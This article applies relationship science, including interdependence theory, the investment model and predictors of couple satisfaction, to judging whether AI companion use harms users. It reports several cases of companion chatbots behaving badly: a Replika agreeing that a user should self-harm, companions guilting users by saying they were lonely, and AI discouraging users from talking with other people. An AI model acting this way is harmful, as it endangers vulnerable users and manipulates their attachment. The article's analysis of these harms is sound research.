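# Using relationship science to judge whether AI companion use harms users

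## What AI companions are and what it means to be harmed by one

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. Some products are made mainly for this. On Replika, which launched in 2017, users design a character, write its backstory and choose their relationship with it. Some relationship options, such as partner or spouse, cost extra, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025). Character.AI offers a range of personas to talk to. XiaoIce, which Microsoft developed, has 660 million subscribers, according to Smith, Bradbury and Karney's *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025). A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes an AI companion when someone talks to it because they are lonely.

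People grew attached to chatbots long before the current ones existed. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, did little more than rephrase what users typed, as a psychotherapist might. Smith and colleagues recount that its users still felt it understood them, and that some asked for time alone with it. Today's companions run on large language models, which generate replies from patterns in huge amounts of text, so they can converse about nearly anything. The number of companion chatbots grew by 700% between 2022 and 2025, according to *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* (2026).

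People disagree about whether all this is good for users, and much of the disagreement concerns things that psychologists already measure between people. Relationship science, the empirical study of how close relationships form, work, last and end, has over fifty years of theory and questionnaires on why people stay with a partner, what alternatives they have, and how well they feel understood. The same tools might show whether a companion helps or harms the person using it. That depends on what counts as a companion relationship and what counts as harm, both of which are harder to define than they seem.

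### How common companion use is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census, that preceded an experiment on companion use. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users went to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship.

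Newer surveys give similar headline figures, but their definitions vary a lot. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users, defined as anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. According to the detailed tables published with it (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 66% of these companion users had used AI for entertainment, 20% when feeling lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That means about 5% of all internet-using adults had used AI when feeling lonely, and between 2% and 3% for romantic chat. Among the companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, which only 1% named as the chatbot they used most.

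Even within that group, the answers depended on how the question was worded. When the pollsters asked whether respondents considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated. When the pollsters offered three descriptions of the relationship, 17% picked the one comparing AI to a friend or confidante, and 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator.

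Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) reports that between 10% and 15% of young American adults with a human partner are in regular contact with an AI romantic companion, and another 20% to 30% have at least tried one.

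"About a third" and "a few per cent" are both defensible estimates of how many people have an AI companion. The larger group consists largely of people who chat with ChatGPT now and then. Findings about them may not apply well to someone who talks to a Replika partner every night, and vice versa.

### What makes a relationship close

Relationship scientists say two people have some kind of relationship when each person's actions affect the other, which they call interdependence. In 1983 the psychologist Harold Kelley and colleagues gave the field its standard definition of a close relationship, which is one where this mutual influence is strong, frequent, diverse (spanning many kinds of activity) and long-lasting. Neighbours who have greeted each other in the lift every morning for ten years have influenced each other often and for a long time, but only weakly and in one kind of activity.

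The word "mutual" is hard to apply to a chatbot. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot can strongly influence its user every day for years, while the user changes little about the chatbot beyond its replies. Some researchers look mainly at what the user gets from the relationship, and they accept that it can serve some of the same purposes as a human one. Critics answer that a partner without empathy or needs offers only an imitation of a relationship. The word "companionship" is also disputed because it implies a mutuality that may not exist, according to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users.

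Researchers can judge harm before this question is settled. Many relationship questionnaires ask one partner at a time what they feel, expect and intend, so a chatbot's user can fill them in too. The answers may not mean what they would about a husband or a friend, though. When Gallup asked young people to rate their AI companions, almost half of the Australians who had one called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Gault reports that the researchers warned against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, since young people may expect different things from the two.

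### Quality, stability and wellbeing

A "good relationship" with a companion could mean at least three things. Relationship quality is the person's judgment of how good the relationship is, which researchers usually measure as satisfaction. Relationship stability is whether the relationship continues, whatever its quality. User wellbeing is how the person's life is going, including their mood, their loneliness and their ties to other people.

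The closure of an app called Soulmate in 2023 shows that a relationship with an AI companion can be high in quality even when it is unstable and the user's life is not going well. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of Soulmate users around the time of the shutdown, and Scientific American describes what they told her. Many found their companion a more satisfying friend than those they had met in real life, so quality was high. Many also said they had come to the app after a loss or out of isolation, which suggests that their lives were not going especially well. The relationships' stability depended on neither of these things, because the companions disappeared when the app closed. One man, whose companion was called Anne, said he felt he was losing the love of his life. A satisfaction questionnaire from the month before could not have predicted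 that ending, and a higher score would probably have meant a worse loss for him.

Quality and wellbeing are the easiest pair to confuse. In the Elon University poll, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16% that they felt worse. These answers reflect the quality of the conversations rather than users' overall wellbeing, because a person can feel better after every chat during a year in which they see less and less of their friends.

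### Harm as a comparison

More Americans think that chatbots hurt than help the people who turn to them for social and mental health support, as Yam and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. Testing a belief like that requires a meaning for "hurt". The most workable one is a comparison: a companion harms a user if the user is worse off with it than they would have been otherwise. Write W(companion) for the person's wellbeing with the companion and W(alternative) for their wellbeing in the life they would have led instead. The effect of the companion is

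W(companion) − W(alternative)

and harm means that this number is negative.

This differs from comparing the person before and after use. Someone whose mood worsens over six months of companion use may have been getting worse already, and might have declined further without the companion. If their mood improves, they may be getting over a breakup.

Whether a companion harms someone then depends on what it is compared with. One could compare it with nothing, or with its likely substitute, which might be a friend or a diary (or, for some people, nothing). For example, a chatbot may well be doing a woman good if she talks to it for an hour every evening and would otherwise have spent that hour awake and worrying. It may be doing her harm if she would otherwise have phoned her sister, even though the conversations could be identical, word for word. Users do differ in the alternatives they have.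 One respondent to the Elon University poll described being very isolated by ill health and relying on AI for social contact, while the partnered young adults in the Wheatley Institute's report had somebody else to talk to.

Comparing a companion with what the user would likely have instead is fairer than using one baseline for everyone. A single baseline would be simpler, but it mostly decides the answer in advance, because almost any companion looks good compared with nothing and bad compared with a devoted friend. The likely substitute is also the hardest baseline to pin down, since nobody can observe it. Rose Guingrich, who studies cognitive psychology at Princeton, put the question about heavy users to Scientific American: "What are these individuals' alternatives and how accessible are those alternatives?"

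A companion can leave someone worse off by two routes. One is direct harm, where something in the interaction itself does the damage. Linnea Laestadius, who researches public health policy, and colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. Many users praised the app for its support. But in one case it had agreed that a user should self-harm, and other users felt guilty or unhappy when it told them that it was lonely and missed them. (In 2023 Replika's maker posted a safety page stating that it had tuned its models to respond more safely when users mention self-harm.)

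The other route to harm is lost opportunity. A user may enjoy every conversation and still lose what the conversations replaced. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, raise the possibility that people will socialise less with each other if a chatbot provides the benefits of a relationship without the effort.

Direct harm and lost opportunity require different evidence. Direct harm often shows up in a chat log, and users can report at least some of it. In the Elon University poll, 15% said that AI at times made them feel less in touch with reality, and 6% that it at times discouraged them from talking with other people. Lost opportunity doesn't show up in the log, and users can't reliably report it because they would have to know what would have happened if they had spent the time differently.

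### How researchers measure wellbeing

Most studies of companion users rely on a few standard questionnaires, or on pieces of them.

| Scale | What people answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated from others | 20 questions, or 3 in a common short form; higher means lonelier |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and found daily life interesting | 5 questions, usually converted to 0–100; higher is better |
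| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) | How often in the past two weeks they had symptoms of depression, such as low mood, loss of interest or poor sleep | 9 questions in the PHQ-9, total 0–27; higher is worse |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | How far they agree with statements about their relationships, sense of meaning, mastery, life satisfaction and more | 54 statements; higher mostly means better |

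The choice among these measures affects what a study can detect. The PHQ picks up illness but hardly distinguishes a fair life from a very good one. A companion that soothes its user at night might improve their WHO-5 score without changing how lonely they are. Researchers also shorten measures and combine items on different aspects of wellbeing. *The Rise of AI Companions* measured the wellbeing of 1,131 Character.AI users with six items from the thriving inventory, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Averaging such items into one score can hide opposite changes in mood and social ties.

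The designers of loneliness scales also had no reason to foresee that people might get companionship from a chatbot. Someone who talks to one all evening may honestly answer that they never lack companionship, which lowers their loneliness score just as making a friend would. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a loneliness scale alone whether an AI companion has improved a person's ties to other people, and have to ask about human contact separately.

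### What each kind of study can show

A one-time survey can show how common something is and what is associated with it. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Loneliness may have led them to the AI, the AI may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have caused both. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which. Surveys of companion users are also limited because, as Guingrich points out, the people who choose to answer may differ from those who do not.

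In a repeated survey, the same people answer the same questions two or more times. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which also covers Character.AI users, is an example. Researchers can use such data to check whether people who used a companion more in the first round had lower wellbeing in the second than their starting wellbeing would predict. This helps show which came first, but a divorce between the two rounds, for example, could still have both lowered a person's wellbeing and led them to the chatbot.

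In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is very probably an effect of what they received. That effect is relative to whatever the other group received. Guingrich's trial gave people who had never used a companion three weeks with one, and compared them with people using word-puzzle apps. Her early results, which are neutral to fairly positive, show how a companion compares with word puzzles but not how it compares with a friend. Kirk and colleagues randomised how warmly the AI behaved, so their trial compares different levels of warmth. Trials are also short, and the people in them did not go looking for a companion. Even within a trial, a link between loneliness and how long participants chose to chat is only a correlation, because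 the researchers did not assign that time.

Researchers often report survey results as a standardised coefficient, written β (beta). It is the average difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the model stay the same. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Researchers calculate β by multiplying the ordinary coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation and dividing by the outcome's. This puts minutes of chatting and points on a loneliness scale in the same unit, standard deviations.

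Suppose a study finds β = −0.10 between companion use and wellbeing, with no other variables in the model. People whose use is one standard deviation above average score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean in wellbeing. If the scale is the WHO-5 and its standard deviation is 20 points, the difference is 2 points out of 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of people at that level of use have above-average wellbeing, compared with 50% if there were no link. Differences in use account for 1% of the variation in wellbeing (0.10 squared).

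A β of that size is small for any one person, and it is evidence of cause only if the study design allows causal conclusions. It is also an average, so the same −0.10 could come from slightly lower wellbeing in nearly every heavy user, or from much lower wellbeing in a few and no difference in most.

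## Which measures predict a good relationship between two people

Psychologists have proposed hundreds of things that might make a relationship good, from the partners' personalities to how they argue. A typical study tests a few dozen of them on a few hundred people, so for a long time nobody could say which mattered most. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. In every dataset, both partners had answered questionnaires at least twice, and on average four times over 14 months. The researchers used the first round of answers to try to predict relationship quality, measured mainly as satisfaction, at the start and end of each study, and how it changed during the study.

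The researchers sorted 2,413 possible predictors of relationship quality into two groups. Relationship-specific measures are about the relationship or the partner, such as how often the couple fights. Individual measures are about the person answering, such as their age or how depressed they are. Because both partners had answered, the researchers could predict one person's satisfaction from that person's own answers, their partner's, or both. The main analysis left out trust, intimacy, love and passion because these are arguably part of relationship quality.

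### How a random forest makes a prediction

With so many measures, ordinary statistical methods can easily find patterns that exist in one group of people only by chance. Joel and colleagues therefore used random forests, a machine-learning method built from decision trees. A decision tree splits people into groups by their answers. It might first separate those who think their partner is very committed from those who don't, then split each group again by how often they fight. It predicts a new person's satisfaction by taking the average for the group they land in.

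A single tree tends to fit the quirks of the people it was built on. A random forest averages the predictions of thousands of trees (5,000 per model in this study). Each tree is built from a random sample of the people and considers only a random selection of the measures at each split. The method then tests these predictions on people who were not used to build the trees. It also detects combinations of measures, for example if fighting bothered only people who were already anxious.

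### What predicted satisfaction

A person's own relationship-specific answers explained 45% of the variation in satisfaction at the start. If satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of 1 point on a seven-point scale, guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of 1 point, and a model that explains 45% of the variation would cut that to about 0.74. That is a strong result for psychology, but predictions about any one person could still be far off. By the end of the studies, the first round of relationship-specific answers explained at most 18% of the variation. Individual measures explained less, up to 21% at the start and 12% at the end.

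The five most reliable relationship-specific predictors were:

- perceived partner commitment, or how far people think their partner wants the relationship to last
- appreciation, such as feeling lucky to have the partner
- sexual satisfaction
- perceived partner satisfaction, or how happy people think the relationship makes their partner
- conflict

Among the individual measures, those that best predicted relationship quality were life satisfaction, negative affect (feelings such as distress and irritability), depression, and two forms of insecure attachment (discomfort with closeness and worry about relationships). Gender, education, ethnicity and having children were weak predictors.

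The measures are ranked by success rate, the share of tests in which a measure contributed to the prediction. Perceived partner commitment contributed in 85% of its tests and conflict in 69%. The success rate does not measure the size or direction of an effect, so this gap does not mean that commitment matters a quarter more than conflict.

A bigger reason not to read too much into the order is that these measures may largely reflect one overall feeling about the relationship. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, asked American adults in relationships hundreds of questions from established questionnaires and examined how much the answers had in common. In their second study, which covered 34 supposedly separate qualities, a single overall factor accounted for 82% of the variation that the answers shared. The questions that best captured this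 factor were general ones about being happy with the partner and feeling loved and respected. Kim and colleagues think that people answer specific questions based on their overall feeling about the relationship, a tendency psychologists call sentiment override. For example, someone who can't remember how often their partner hugged them this week may answer "a lot" because they are happy with the relationship.

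*Pseudo Effects* reports experiments in which people rated meaningless statements such as "My relationship has very good Saturn". The ratings still correlated moderately with satisfaction and commitment, and they predicted both three weeks later.

So some of the 45% is probably people's overall feeling predicting itself. Kim and colleagues' survey may exaggerate the problem, because a long run of similar questions could itself push people towards uniform answers. But the same could easily happen with companion users. A man who is fond of his Replika will tend to rate it as committed, caring and understanding, and a researcher who gives him ten relationship questionnaires may learn little more than that he likes it. Kim and colleagues recommend more concrete questions about how often particular things happen. For companion users, these could include how many evenings they spent with friends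 last week, or how often they stayed up late chatting with the companion.

### The partner's answers added nothing

Joel and colleagues explained 45% of the variation using only the person's own answers about the relationship. Adding the partner's answers about the relationship raised this to 46%, and using every measure from both people gave 44%. The partner's answers explained 15% on their own, but added almost nothing once the person's own answers were included. Personality and other individual traits also had some predictive value on their own, but likewise added almost nothing to the person's answers about the relationship.

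If a partner's answers don't improve predictions even in relationships between people, an AI companion user's own answers may be enough to predict how satisfied that user is. That would be useful because relationship researchers go to great trouble to question both partners, and a chatbot has no experience of the relationship that they could check its answers against.

One partner's answers may not be enough for much beyond predicting that partner's satisfaction. Joel and colleagues suggest that the other partner's experience affects this satisfaction through what the first partner perceives. Suppose Alex is losing interest in her relationship with Amir. She becomes less attentive, Amir notices, and his satisfaction falls. His answers are enough to predict his satisfaction because they partly track her actual loss of interest. A chatbot user's belief that the companion wants to stay forever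 could predict the user's satisfaction just as well, but the companion may have no such desire.

### Change was nearly unpredictable

No combination of measures explained more than 5% of the variation in how satisfaction changed over time. In the example above, explaining 5% would cut the typical error from 1 point to about 0.97. The first round of answers could predict some of the satisfaction at the end because people who start out happy tend to stay fairly happy, but those answers barely predicted whose satisfaction would rise or fall.

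Part of this is probably noise, since a change score includes the measurement error from every round used to calculate it. But Joel and colleagues also think change comes largely from events after the first questionnaire, such as a stressful experience or the birth of a child.

Relationship questionnaires are worst at predicting change, and for AI companions this matters more than the 45%. Harm will often build up gradually, as when a user sees a little less of their friends each month, so a researcher needs to predict in January which users will be worse off by December.

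A score at the start of companion use is therefore poor evidence of how that use will turn out. Researchers would do better to ask the same people repeatedly about their lives as well as their companions.

### Relationship quality and health

Relationship quality would still be useful if it were a reliable sign of wellbeing. Researchers have measured a link between the two in spouses many times, usually as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals β when there is only one predictor.

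Marital quality is most clearly linked to mental health. *Marital Quality and Health* (Robles, Slatcher and colleagues, 2014) summarises a meta-analysis by Proulx, Helms and Buehler (2007), which found that people in better marriages had better psychological wellbeing. The correlation was r = 0.37 when both were measured at the same time and r = 0.25 in studies that followed people over time. At 0.25, someone whose marriage is one standard deviation better than average would later score about 5 points above average on the 100-point WHO-5 wellbeing scale, if the scale's standard deviation is 20 points.

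Robles and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 126 articles covering more than 72,000 people and found that better marriages went with better physical health, with average correlations between 0.07 and 0.21. The correlation with a lower risk of early death was 0.11. These correlations are small, though the researchers judged them similar in size to the links between health and habits such as diet. The mortality figure is based on seven studies and showed signs of publication bias, in which studies that find a link are more likely to be published.

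A newer meta-analysis, *To What Degree Does Martial Quality Predict Longevity?* (Jensen, 2022), also linked better marriages to longer survival. It combined 23 articles with 73,492 participants. In the studies that reported odds, people in better marriages had about 27% higher odds of survival. The link was much stronger among people who were already ill than in the general population.

It is harder to tell what causes what. A bad marriage can make someone ill or depressed, but illness and depression can also strain a marriage. Robles and colleagues found 21 studies that reported results with and without adjustments for factors such as age and income, and the adjustments made little difference. But few studies overall accounted for health habits such as smoking. Evidence for biological explanations is mixed. Spouses in better marriages had smaller rises in heart rate and blood pressure while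 discussing a marital problem (r = −0.13 overall), but Robles and colleagues found no clear link with the stress hormone cortisol. Corso's *Marital Satisfaction and Inflammatory Functioning* combined seven articles and found no significant link with inflammation.

Some of the link with mental health may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. In Kim and colleagues' second study, people's overall feeling about their relationship correlated at 0.61 with their general wellbeing. Both also correlated with how highly people rated their own looks, intelligence and general knowledge, which suggests that some people give more positive answers about everything. That can't explain a lower death rate, so the physical health findings are in one way more convincing, even though they are smaller.

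There is good reason to doubt that satisfaction with a chatbot is as strongly linked to health as satisfaction with a marriage. Married people share meals, money, chores and a bed, and Robles and colleagues suggest that this sharing is why marriage might affect health more than other relationships do. A wife may notice that her husband is short of breath and drive him to hospital. A chatbot could comfort him and might tell him to see a doctor, but only if he mentioned his breathing. If practical help accounts for much of the benefit of a good marriage, satisfaction with a companion will be a weaker sign of health than satisfaction with a spouse. If the benefit comes mainly from feeling calm and cared for, the difference may be smaller.

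### Which predictors a chatbot can have

The table lists several of the predictors that Joel and colleagues tested, with their success rates. The two right-hand columns are inferences from how chatbots work, not research findings.

| Predictor | Success rate | Counterpart with a chatbot | Can the developer set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived partner commitment | 85% | In words only; the company decides whether the relationship lasts | Yes; a chatbot can always profess commitment |
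| Appreciation of the partner | 72% | Yes; the feeling is the user's own | Only indirectly |
| Sexual satisfaction | 71% | Partial; sexual conversation without touch | Largely; the developer can allow, block or charge for it |
| Perceived partner satisfaction | 70% | In words only | Yes; a chatbot can always say it is happy |
| Conflict | 69% | Weak; a chatbot has few interests to defend | Yes; the developer can train it to agree |
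| Perceived responsiveness (feeling understood and cared for) | 69% | Yes | Largely |
| Investment (what a person has put in and would lose by leaving) | 67% | Yes; time, memories and money | Partly, through saved memories and subscriptions |
| Support | 64% | Partial; comfort and advice, but no practical help in person | Partly |
| Relationship length | 57% | Yes | No, though the company can cut it short |
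| Alternatives to the relationship | 52% | Yes; other people, other apps or being alone | Mostly not |
| Living together | 28% | None | No |
| Having children | 10% | None in the ordinary sense | No |

Most of the strong predictors of a good relationship between two people have some counterpart in AI companion use. The predictors without one, living together and having children, were weak even between people. In theory, this makes relationship questionnaires seem well suited to companion users.

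The problem is that a developer can more or less set three of the five best predictors (see the last column): professed commitment, professed happiness and the amount of conflict. Between people, these are informative partly because they are hard to keep up. A husband who says he is committed may have to prove it by moving cities for his wife's job, and if he is unhappy it will probably show. A chatbot can declare its devotion every night without giving anything up, as companions on the Soulmate app could have done until the day it closed.

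High scores for a relationship with an AI companion may not predict much about how that relationship will go. A user who strongly agrees that their companion wants the relationship to last forever may be accurately reporting what the companion says, but its provider could still shut it down.

These measures may also fail to distinguish between companion users, because a measure can only predict differences in satisfaction if people answer it differently. If nearly every user of an app says that the companion is devoted and never picks a fight, those two answers can't predict which users are happier with it. Joel and colleagues' ranking might then look quite different among companion users. Individual traits, which didn't improve predictions once the researchers knew how people saw their relationship, might matter more when everyone has a similar partner. Researchers could test this by asking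 companion users and couples the same questions, and checking how widely the answers vary before comparing what they predict.

The measures that developers control least are probably the most useful for judging harm. For instance, whether someone has good alternatives depends largely on their life outside the app. This measure predicted satisfaction in relationships between people only moderately well, but satisfaction is not the main thing to know about a companion user.

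### Why nobody can forecast a particular relationship

Relationship scientists know what correlates with happiness on average, but they still can't reliably predict whether a particular couple will be happy or stay together. In *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* (2025), Gordon, Thorson and colleagues compare their field to meteorology before modern forecasts. Someone in New York can't use the average temperature across the United States to decide whether to take a sweater.

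The same factor can affect couples differently, which an average can hide. On average, similarity between partners has little or no link with how relationships turn out. Similarity may help some couples and hurt others, so that the effects cancel out. The average result would then be correct but would mislead almost everyone who applied it to themselves. Companion use could also help some users and harm others while showing little effect on average.

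A lack of suitable data also makes forecasting difficult. Gordon and colleagues argue that it would take frequent measurements over long periods, from moments in a conversation up to years, along with information about the couple's health, friends, money and culture. Few studies have combined daily measurement with years of follow-up, because doing so is expensive and tiring for the people involved.

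Early studies with finer data are interesting but small. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, tracked the emotions of 101 couples during one positive and one negative conversation. Emotions in the positive conversation, including how closely the partners' feelings moved together, helped predict which couples would separate within two years, but emotions in the negative conversation did not. Only 17 couples separated, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result. This kind of measure also has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, which has no recorded feelings to compare with the user's.

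Companion researchers could have more detailed long-term data than couples researchers do, because companies can keep a timestamped record of every message. But these logs wouldn't show what the chatting replaced. Gordon and colleagues propose using smartphones to collect information such as call records and location, with people's permission. Similar data could show whether companion users were seeing less of other people.

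Even with better data, researchers could not predict some relationship endings. Gordon and colleagues note that sudden events such as an illness or a death can change a relationship without warning. The shutdown of a companion app, as happened with Soulmate, can do the same for its users.

A forecast is also useful only if it predicts an outcome that matters. Researchers have often counted a lasting relationship as a success and a breakup as a failure, but Gordon and colleagues think the field should question this. The rule works especially poorly for AI companions. If someone downloads one after a divorce, talks to it every night for three months and deletes it because they have started seeing friends again, the rule would count that as a failure.

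## Commitment: why people stay, and why staying is not proof of benefit

People sometimes stay for years in relationships that make them unhappy, or leave ones they enjoy. Psychologists explain this with a measure called commitment, which is a person's attachment to a relationship and intention to stay in it. Happiness is only one of the things that raise commitment.

Caryl Rusbult, who developed one of the main theories of commitment, became interested in the subject as a graduate student in 1976, during a car journey from Los Angeles back to North Carolina. Her travelling companion asked why people stick with their partners, and she spent most of Arizona and New Mexico describing research on attraction, such as the effects of good looks and shared attitudes. That research explained why people like each other, but not why they stay. At the Texas border, according to Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga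 (2011) in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, her companion asked the same question again.

### Satisfaction and dependence

Rusbult drew part of her answer from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1959. The theory starts with a relationship's outcomes, which are its rewards minus its costs, as the person sees them. Company and feeling understood are rewards, while arguments and subscription fees are costs. *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations* (Rusbult, 1980) calculates outcomes by multiplying the value of each feature of the relationship by how much it matters to the person, then adding the results. Suppose someone rates an AI companion's constant availability at +4 and its lack of a body at −2, and availability matters twice as much to them. Their outcome is (2 × 4) − (1 × 2) = 6.

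People judge these outcomes against two standards. The comparison level (CL) is what they have come to expect from relationships, given their own past and the relationships they see around them. The comparison level for alternatives (CLalt) is the best outcome they think they could get outside the relationship, whether from another partner, from friends or from being alone. This gives two formulas:

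satisfaction = outcomes − CL

dependence = outcomes − CLalt

Satisfaction is how good the relationship is compared with what the person expected. Dependence is how much worse off they think they would be without it.

Suppose Nadia and Owen use the same AI companion. To use illustrative numbers, both get outcomes worth 6 from it and expect 4. Their satisfaction is the difference, 2, so they would score the same on a satisfaction questionnaire. But Nadia's best alternative, time with her friends, is worth 5 to her, while Owen's is worth only 1 to him. Dependence is the outcome minus the value of the best alternative, so Nadia's is 1 and Owen's is 5.

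This matters most when the companion gets worse. Suppose an update makes it duller, and both users' outcomes drop to 2 and their satisfaction to −2. Nadia's dependence falls to −3, so she would do better with her friends and will probably gradually stop using the companion. Owen's dependence is still positive, at 1. He will probably keep using a companion that disappoints him because everything else he can think of looks worse.

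### Investments

If satisfaction and alternatives were all that counted, people would leave whenever a relationship hit a bad patch or someone better came along. Rusbult therefore added investments, which are the things a person has put into a relationship and would lose by leaving. Some go in directly, such as time, secrets and emotional effort. Others become attached to the relationship along the way, such as mutual friends or a shared home. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, wrote the full model as:

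commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investments

Rusbult's formulas subtract the comparison level, which is what a person expects from relationships, from both the current relationship and the alternative, so the comparison level cancels out of commitment. Commitment then equals dependence plus investments. In theory, people's expectations affect how satisfied they are, but not whether they stay.

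If Nadia's investment in her companion is 4, her commitment after the bad update is −3 + 4 = 1, so she may also stay, even though her friends now offer her more.

Rusbult first tested the model by asking 171 students to imagine being someone whose partner had moved away and who had to decide whether to start dating another person. The couple had been together for either a month or a year. In some of the year-long versions, the partner's father was also the character's boss, so dating someone else would mean quitting a job. Students felt more committed when more was at stake and when the new person was less appealing. With the partner 60 miles away, average commitment was about 15.9 out of 27 for a one-month relationship with an appealing alternative, and 19.8 when the job was at stake and the alternative was unappealing. Moving the partner 1,000 miles away instead of 60 made no statistically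 clear difference.

She then had 34 students in real relationships, most only a few weeks old, fill in a questionnaire every 17 days for seven months. Those who stayed with their partners became more satisfied and invested more, and their alternatives got worse, while the reverse happened to those who left. The students whose partners left them showed what Rusbult called entrapment. Their satisfaction grew relatively little, but they kept investing heavily and their alternatives declined. Only ten of the relationships ended, so the entrapment finding comes from very few people.

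### The questionnaire

*The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) turned the model into a questionnaire. People rate most statements from 0 (do not agree at all) to 8 (agree completely). The right-hand column of the table is an inference about how each part would work with a chatbot.

| Part of the scale | Sample statement | With an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Our relationship makes me very happy" | Works much as it does with a person |
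| Quality of alternatives | "My alternatives are attractive to me" | Ambiguous; a user might think of friends, a human partner, a rival app or being alone |
| Investments | "I have invested a great deal of time in our relationship" | Works, and usage logs could check it |
| Commitment | "I want our relationship to last for a very long time" | Works as a measure of what the user wants, though the company can end the relationship |

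Other statements apply less well to AI companions. One commitment item is about how likely the person is to date someone else within a year. A woman who has a husband and a Replika boyfriend would struggle to answer it, and her answer might not help predict whether she will keep using the app. An investment item is about whether a breakup would complicate relationships with friends and family, but for many companion users a breakup might make those relationships simpler.

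Relationship researchers have defined "dependence" in two ways. Rusbult and colleagues count investments as one of its sources, along with satisfaction and poor alternatives. In the older formula, dependence is only the gap between a relationship's outcomes and those available elsewhere. Both differ from emotional dependence, which involves needing the companion to cope.

### How well the model works between people

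*Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003) combined 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Commitment correlated at 0.68 with satisfaction, −0.48 with the quality of alternatives and 0.46 with investments. Together, the three explained 61% of the variation in commitment. A larger meta-analysis, *Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima, 2019), covered 50,427 people and found similar correlations of 0.65 for satisfaction, −0.43 for alternatives and 0.53 for investments.

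People's overall feeling about their partner probably inflates these figures, as it does with other relationship questionnaires. Predicting whether people stay is a tougher test. Across 12 studies, Le and Agnew found a correlation of 0.47 between commitment and later staying or leaving, so commitment accounted for about 22% of the variation.

Rusbult and colleagues also describe a later meta-analysis of breakups among unmarried couples, with nearly 38,000 participants in 137 studies. People whose relationships ended had been less committed than those whose relationships lasted, by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If commitment scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and we picked one person from each at random, the person whose relationship lasted would have been more committed about 72% of the time. Commitment therefore predicts staying well by the standards of psychology, but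 predictions based on it would still be wrong for many couples.

Researchers have also used the model successfully outside relationships, to predict commitment to jobs, banks, brands and cricket, and even support for NATO membership. This makes it more likely that the model will work with AI companions. But because it works so broadly, finding that satisfaction and investments predict commitment to a chatbot would not show whether the user's attachment is closer to love for a spouse or to a customer's loyalty to a bank.

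### What happened when Replika changed

In early 2023, Replika's users went through something close to a natural test of commitment. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted and sexted now replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let users who had signed up before February switch back to their original companions.

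Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick studied commitment in 29 Replika users who considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. The participants were 20 men and 9 women, aged 16 to 72 (Mendelson, 2025, *What It's Like To Date An AI Chatbot*). The researchers recruited them from online Replika communities, asked open-ended questions and looked for recurring themes in the written answers (Petrova, 2025, *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI*).

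All the parts of the investment model appear in their answers. Many were satisfied because the chatbot met needs that people had not. Some compared it with poor alternatives, such as a distant partner or exes who had never made them feel wanted. They had also invested a great deal by sharing secrets about trauma and suicidal thoughts, and some had role-played marriages and pregnancies. However, Mendelson notes that some participants could not fully commit because they wanted physical intimacy or because other people disapproved.

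One woman said that any future partner should have a character like her Replika's. In interdependence theory's terms, her comparison level, the standard she judges relationships against, had gone up. If it rose from 4 to 6, a human relationship with outcomes of 5 would go from satisfying (+1) to disappointing (−1), even though the partner had not changed.

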